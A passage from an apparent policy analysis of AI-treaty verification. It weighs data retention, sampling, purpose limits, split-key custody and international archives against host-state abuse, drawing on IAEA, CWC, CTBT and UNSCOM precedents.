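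Nobody has built the complete device, but its components exist, and Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would also leave a large gap in coverage, because an operator could hide information in the model's choice of words. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Re-running the model exactly could close most of this gap, but the operator would have to record more about each job, including which requests the chips processed together. Checking one customer's answer could then require using other customers' questions.

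### The store behind the hashes

The verifier can challenge a hash only if someone still has the original data. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator must keep everything that went into the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as the operator wants to be able to prove compliance. They don't set a period, but their storage estimate assumes a year.

By one estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Most of that is repetitive formatting around each token. The answers themselves would come to about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 25 petabytes at four bytes each, which would fit on about 900 hard drives costing €450,000 in total. The users' questions would add to this, but cost would not stop an operator from keeping a year of conversations, or a government from copying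 them.

The design protects this store from the verifier, who gets only hashes, but a host state could send police to the operator for the originals. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies now let business customers choose to have none of their data retained. A newspaper that chose this option to protect its sources would lose that protection if the treaty required the company to keep every question for a year.

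Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. They work differently against a host state than against a thief or a foreign inspector:

- **Exempt small customers.** Their data never enters the store, which is the best protection for a dissident group. The verifier would have to take their word about their data and check the identities of a few to make sure that they really were small. A customer might also fail to notice that a somewhat smaller model than declared had processed its data, leaving computing power free for something else.
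- **Let customers keep their own data.** The host would have to approach each customer instead of searching one large store, and the customer would know about the demand. Small groups might lose the records or lack the staff to look after them.
- **Store the data in the customer's own country.** This may help a foreign company, but a local activist's data would stay within the host's reach.
- **Keep it for only a few days.** A raid would then expose a week of conversations instead of a year's, about 98% less.
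- **Keep only a sample.** The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator keeps the data behind those and deletes the rest.

Sampling could greatly reduce the amount of data stored. If each hash covered 100 packets with one token each, the 100,000-chip cluster would produce about 170 billion hashes a day. Keeping the data behind 3,200 of them would mean deleting all but one in 54 million groups of packets. The verifier should wait until it has the day's hashes before choosing which data to keep, because an operator that learned the choices earlier could adjust its remaining work.

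Keeping less data for less time makes later investigations harder. If an engineer reported in June that the operator had hidden a training run in January, the retained sample might contain nothing about it, and the rest of the data would have been deleted. Keeping data longer lets a verifier check more such reports, but it also gives a new government more to read.

### Rules on use, deletion and access

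Deletion requirements can conflict with domestic law. China requires network logs to be kept for at least six months, so a treaty that required deletion after a week would need an exemption there for any data that counted as a log. Technical studies may not consider such conflicts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, assesses technical feasibility but not legal or sovereignty problems.

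A purpose limit would list the questions that officials may use the data to answer and forbid all other uses. The list should be short, with questions such as whether a run exceeded the treaty's limit and whether the operator declared the run. A purpose as broad as "national security" would permit almost anything. An access log would record who opened which file, when, and for which listed purpose. Someone outside the host state should keep a copy, because the officials the log is meant to restrain could otherwise edit it.

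Published designs let independent engineers look for hidden outputs, and Cankaya and colleagues intend their device's specification to be open. But openness can also help a cheat. Shavit would let verifiers keep some of their tests for forged transcripts secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. A treaty could require everything about what a device records to be published and let the verifier keep secret only which records it will check. Users need to know what is recorded, but a cheat would benefit mainly from knowing which records will be checked.

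The table lists each measure's drawbacks for the verifier and how a hostile host could get around it. The last column is inferred from the designs.

| Measure | Cost in detection power | What a hostile host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and rounding | Small or divided runs can disappear | Demand the billing records behind the totals |
| Hashes with later checks at a neutral site | Small while the originals exist | Demand the originals from the operator |
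| A random sample, with the rest deleted | Most later reports are impossible to check | Order the operator to keep everything |
| Secure processors | Small unless someone breaks the processor | Break it, or copy the data before it goes in |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Undeclared runs remain invisible | Copy the data before the operator deletes it |
| Purpose limits | Small | Ignore the limit or reinterpret it |
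| Deletion dates | Older violations are lost | Keep a secret copy |
| Access logs | None | Copy the data by a route the log doesn't cover |
| Published device designs | Cheats can study the device | Install a device that differs from the design |

The purpose limit, the deletion date and the access log all depend on the host government obeying them, so they are most useful against a careless official or someone who later steals the data. Deletion also offers some protection against a government that later turns hostile, because an order to keep everything can't recover conversations that have already been deleted.

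A treaty could also set different retention periods for different records. The few developers of very large models might have to keep their training transcripts for years, since these developers are already well known and a violation might come to light late. Records of what ordinary users asked a chatbot could be deleted within days, once the verifier had drawn its sample. If the treaty limited only training, the operator might not need to keep these user records at all.

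## Who holds the data: international custody and host sovereignty

Negotiators have to decide who keeps any monitoring data that isn't deleted. They could leave the data and its keys with the host state, give both to an international body abroad, lock the data up in the host state so that nobody can open it alone, or send every member a copy. Earlier nuclear and chemical agreements have used some version of each.

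The table compares who could do what with the stored data.

| Arrangement | Read | Copy | Withhold | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host keeps the data and reports summaries | The host; the verifier sees summaries | The host | The host | The host |
| International body keeps it abroad | The body's staff | The body | The host, by sending nothing more | The body |
| Two seals, data in the host state | Nobody, unless someone breaks a seal | Whoever breaks a seal | The host or the verifier | The host |
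| Split keys, data in the host state | Enough key holders acting together | Anyone, but only in encrypted form | The host, or enough key holders | The host, unless a copy is abroad |
| Every member receives everything | Every member | Every member | The host, before sending | Nobody can destroy all the copies |

### Summaries from the host

Nuclear safeguards rely heavily on records kept in the inspected country. A plant's operator keeps the detailed accounts, and IAEA inspectors visit the plant to compare them with the government's reports. Under the agency's standard agreement, a state can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, provided inspectors can return to re-examine it.

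Under this arrangement, the host government keeps the detailed records and the verifier receives only totals. This suits a government that fears foreign spies, because few copies leave the country, but it doesn't protect customers from the government itself. The host also decides which records to keep. Requiring it to send the verifier a hash of each day's log would prevent it from changing the log undetected, but not from losing or deleting it.

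### An archive abroad

An international body that keeps detailed records needs strict rules about who sees them. The IAEA may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to other states, with narrow exceptions. Its staff can give the Board of Governors specific information, but only as much as the Board needs. Since 35 governments sit on the Board, some of a state's information may still reach its rivals.

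The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which runs the Convention, sorts information into three levels of sensitivity and gives staff only what their work requires. Inspectors should remove as little information as possible from a plant, and the organization should, where it can, store it in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A commission hears disputes about leaks.

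The Convention also requires governments to use confidential information they receive from the organization only for the Convention's purposes. This limit doesn't cover declarations a government collects from its own companies, so domestic law governs what else the government may do with them. The American law that implements the Convention protects companies' confidential information from public-records requests, but allows other federal agencies to obtain it to enforce other laws.

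An AI treaty that copied this wording would let the national authority send a customer's file to the tax office. To prevent this, the treaty would have to apply the same purpose limit to data the authority collects at home.

Immunity from national law is the strongest legal protection for an archive abroad. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives, and all documents belonging to it or held by it, "inviolable wherever located", so police in a member state may not legally search a UN server on their own territory. A new AI body outside the UN would need its own immunity agreement, as the IAEA did. It would also need a headquarters agreement with the country where it had its offices, like the IAEA's with Austria, to keep local police out.

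This immunity protects the archive but not the information in it. Britain's House of Lords held in 1987 that documents the International Tin Council had passed to outsiders were no longer part of its protected archives. By the same reasoning, a report that the AI body sent back to the host's national authority would probably lose its protection on arrival, and the operator's original log would never have been protected.

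Immunity does not keep out spies either. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the chemical weapons organization's headquarters. The officers' car contained equipment for breaking into the organization's wireless network. An AI body's archive would be a more attractive target if it held the chip registers and training records of every major power.

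Estonia runs much of its government online. To guard against losing its data centers to an attack or an occupation, it agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up a "data embassy", a set of servers in a Luxembourg data center that hold copies of important records such as the land and population registers. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. The two governments made this agreement a separate treaty because the rules for ordinary embassies don't clearly cover servers.

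A verifier could ask for a similar room inside a monitored data center, which would put its records beyond the lawful reach of the host's police without sending them abroad. But the host government might have a strong reason to read those records, whereas Luxembourg has little reason to read Estonia's land register. The host would also control the building's power, its network cables and the road to it.

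### Iran's sealed recordings

Iran provides a precedent for keeping monitoring recordings in the host state. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it let the IAEA install more cameras and instruments than its basic safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures, but agreed to let the equipment keep running, with the recordings held under seal in Iran.

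That September the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace its storage media, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Each side would put its own seal on the stored media. The seals would show if Iran had opened the container, though they wouldn't scramble the recordings. The agency couldn't watch the recordings without Iran's consent.

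The arrangement already had a gap, because an attack in June 2021 had damaged the cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When inspectors examined the remains in September, the storage unit of one destroyed camera was missing, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Iran let inspectors service equipment elsewhere that month but turned them away from Karaj. The inspectors did not install new cameras there until December, so they could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

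On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove all 27 cameras installed only because of the nuclear deal, along with an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that inspectors began the next day and left the cameras and their recordings at the sites under the agency's seals. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three or four weeks. The order did not cover about 40 cameras under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

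The 27 cameras were not reinstalled in time. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore this knowledge.

War then cut off most of the remaining checks. When Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency stopped all inspections in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). In July, an Iranian law suspended cooperation. A second war began in February 2026. By mid-November, the only facility inspectors had visited was the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then, the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. If the old recordings are still at places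 such as Esfahan, where inspectors left some in 2022, no outsider can check the seals.

There is no public evidence that Iran read the sealed recordings, and it had little reason to, since they showed its own workshops. The case is therefore evidence about withholding data rather than host-government capture. Recordings from a commercial data center would show other people's work, and a seal would do less to protect them. The embarrassment of a broken seal, which matters to a government that wants to stay in the treaty, would do little to deter one that has decided to leave.

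### Splitting the key

Encryption would protect recordings even from a government that broke the seals. Each meter or camera would hold only a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. The private key needed for decryption would be divided so that no single party held all of it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide such a key.

Suppose that any three of five holders should be able to open the data. Real keys are numbers nearly 80 digits long, but this example uses a key between 0 and 30, which happens to be 12. A computer picks two more numbers at random, here 5 and 3, and gives each holder a share:

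share of holder x = remainder of (12 + 5x + 3x²) ÷ 31

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| 1. The host state | 20 |
| 2. The rival state | 3 |
| 3. The international body | 23 |
| 4. A neutral state | 18 |
| 5. An independent privacy tribunal abroad | 19 |

The formula describes a curve, and three points are enough to fix it. Holders 3, 4 and 5 can therefore recover the key without either of the big powers, by multiplying their shares by numbers that anyone can work out from the holders' positions:

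10 × 23 − 15 × 18 + 6 × 19 = 74, and the remainder of 74 ÷ 31 is 12

Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key, because every value from 0 to 30 still fits those shares equally well. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the host, so the host can't block an investigation by withholding its share. It also can't read the data without two more shares.

Who holds the shares matters more than how many are needed to open the data. If the operator held a share instead of the tribunal, police could order the operator to hand it over, and the host would need only one more share. If a domestic court held that one, the host could open everything. The two big powers might also agree to help each other read data about their own citizens, so none of the other three holders should depend on either of them.

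Two precautions would make the scheme much safer. Whoever creates the key could secretly keep a copy, so the holders should generate it jointly, using a method that never puts the whole key in one place. The treaty should also require a new key for each site and day, so that using one key would expose one day at one site instead of the whole archive. With 200 sites, that would mean 73,000 keys a year.

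The host could still destroy or withhold the files if the only copy was on its territory, as Iran withheld its recordings. Sending a second encrypted copy abroad every day would prevent that. China and other countries with data localization laws might object, but the foreign copy would be unreadable without three of the five key shares, one of which the host would hold. A treaty could expressly allow such transfers.

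### When every member gets a copy

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a network of 337 stations and laboratories worldwide to detect nuclear explosions. The network records tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Host countries run the stations, which send their readings to a data center in Vienna, and every member state can have both the raw readings and the analysis. The treaty isn't in force because the United States and China, among others, haven't ratified it, but most of the network already operates.

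On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Radiation rose briefly in a nearby city, and American officials suspected an accident with a nuclear-powered missile. Two days later, the Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending radiation data to Vienna. The stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August.

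The station operators reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary, which was legally correct while the treaty was not in force. By 20 August two of the stations were transmitting again and had begun supplying the missing data. The timing made many outside experts suspicious, but nobody has publicly proved that Moscow ordered the stations to stop.

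Because the data was widely shared, it was obvious when Russia stopped sending it, and Russia couldn't take back what it had already sent. Three seismic stations and one that records low-pitched sound had also detected the explosion. An AI verifier would rarely have that kind of backup. Tremors can be detected from other countries, but the power use of one row of servers is hard to measure from abroad, so other stations could not fill the gap if a data center stopped sending data.

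Data sharing can also work between two rivals. Under the START I treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow exchanged almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to play it back. Scher and colleagues describe this exchange in their discussion of precedents for chip monitoring.

Missile readings and seismic records contain no information about private individuals, but a customer registry could. If every member state received the registry, a government could look up an exiled newspaper's chip rentals without the help of a friendly host, and any member could pass the file on. Full sharing would be reasonable for the number of chips at each declared site, since it would let small countries check the verifier's conclusions themselves, but it would be the worst of the arrangements for customers' names.

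### Why a host might refuse

A government may want to keep monitoring data at home because it fears other treaty members, rather than because it plans to abuse the data. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq gave governments good reason for that fear.

The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few experts or listening devices of its own, so it borrowed both from governments. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used this access to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge, using antennas that technicians had hidden in the relay system for the inspectors' video cameras.

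For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. The complaint was partly true, but it was also self-serving, because Iraq had been lying to them about its weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. Its successor hired inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. That reduced the influence of any one government, though an employee can still spy for a government.

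China has made a similar accusation about AI chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and told the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks and supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

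That accusation remains unproven. But American lawmakers had proposed compulsory tracking two months earlier, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends an American company records about chips located abroad, the kind of custody China objected to.

A chip register could also help an attacker choose targets. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips into known facilities makes them "easier to surveil and strike", which they count as a benefit because it deters cheating. The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI hardware used in serious violations. A host asked to report the location of its clusters every 90 days would realize that the reports could be used to attack them. Iran, whose nuclear sites have been bombed in two wars, has cited its "essential security considerations" in opposing access, according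 to the IAEA (2026).

Democracies insist on local custody too. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it prohibited sending samples taken by inspectors in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. The US government would probably make similar demands about recordings from American data centers.

Split keys partly address these concerns, because no rival could read the archive alone. UNSCOM's experience also supports letting the host examine any device before installation. But as with information barriers, an examination that lets the host find a foreign antenna also gives it a chance to add its own. Engineers who work for neither government should therefore be present, and the device should go straight from the examination into a sealed case.

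### Copies made at the source

All these arrangements protect only the record that a treaty device creates. As with the power meter's reading, the host can collect the same information at the source without breaking a seal or obtaining any key shares. It can use its own meter or camera, or order the operator to log the job twice.

International custody is most useful for information that the host couldn't easily create for itself, such as an analysis of the traffic between chips or a foreign inspector's interview notes. It does little to protect customers' names and payment details, which the operator already has. Custody can also change after people have come to rely on it, as Apple's experience in China shows. Foreign engineers could look for unauthorized meters and taps during their visits, but only if a treaty gave them that task.

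### What the AI drafts settle

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps some data in the host state. A developer that wants to train a medium-sized model must show its code and training data to the coalition's technical body. Its staff can review them under supervision, at the training site or through an approved secure channel, with a log of who viewed what and protections against copying. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site. The commentary says these rules should protect personal and health information, trade secrets and bank records in the training data. The rules protect this information from foreign inspectors but not from the host's own officials.

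Other information would leave the country. The technical body could ask for copies of a model during and after training, so the most valuable product might go abroad even though inspectors couldn't leave with a disk. The chip register would also go abroad. The body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China so that each could check for itself. For those two countries, this comes close to full sharing. Two foreign governments would hold the plans of a company in Brazil or India, and the company might not be able to find out who had read them.

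The companion draft gives more weight to confidentiality. Its international agency would keep information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give all members enough to judge the case. This is closer to the IAEA's practice and would better protect companies from foreign governments. But the United States and China would have to trust the agency's judgment, a requirement that the draft by Scher and colleagues tries to avoid.

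Both drafts require the division that receives members' information to take precautions with commercial, industrial and state secrets and "other confidential information". Customers' details could count as confidential, but neither draft mentions them there. The articles on training and chip use also don't specify where camera footage and power readings would be stored, who would hold the keys, or whether the host could keep its own copy. These articles leave much of the technical detail to annexes that nobody has written.

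Those annexes should also cover what happens to the archive when a state leaves the treaty or a new government starts to abuse it. If opening the archive requires three of five key shares, any three holders could make it permanently unreadable by deleting theirs. Holders outside the host state could do this even if its police had seized every disk. The verifier would lose its evidence too, so the treaty would have to specify which records the verifier could move to safety first. It would also have to set how quickly the holders could act, because a new government might press them for their shares as soon as it took office.
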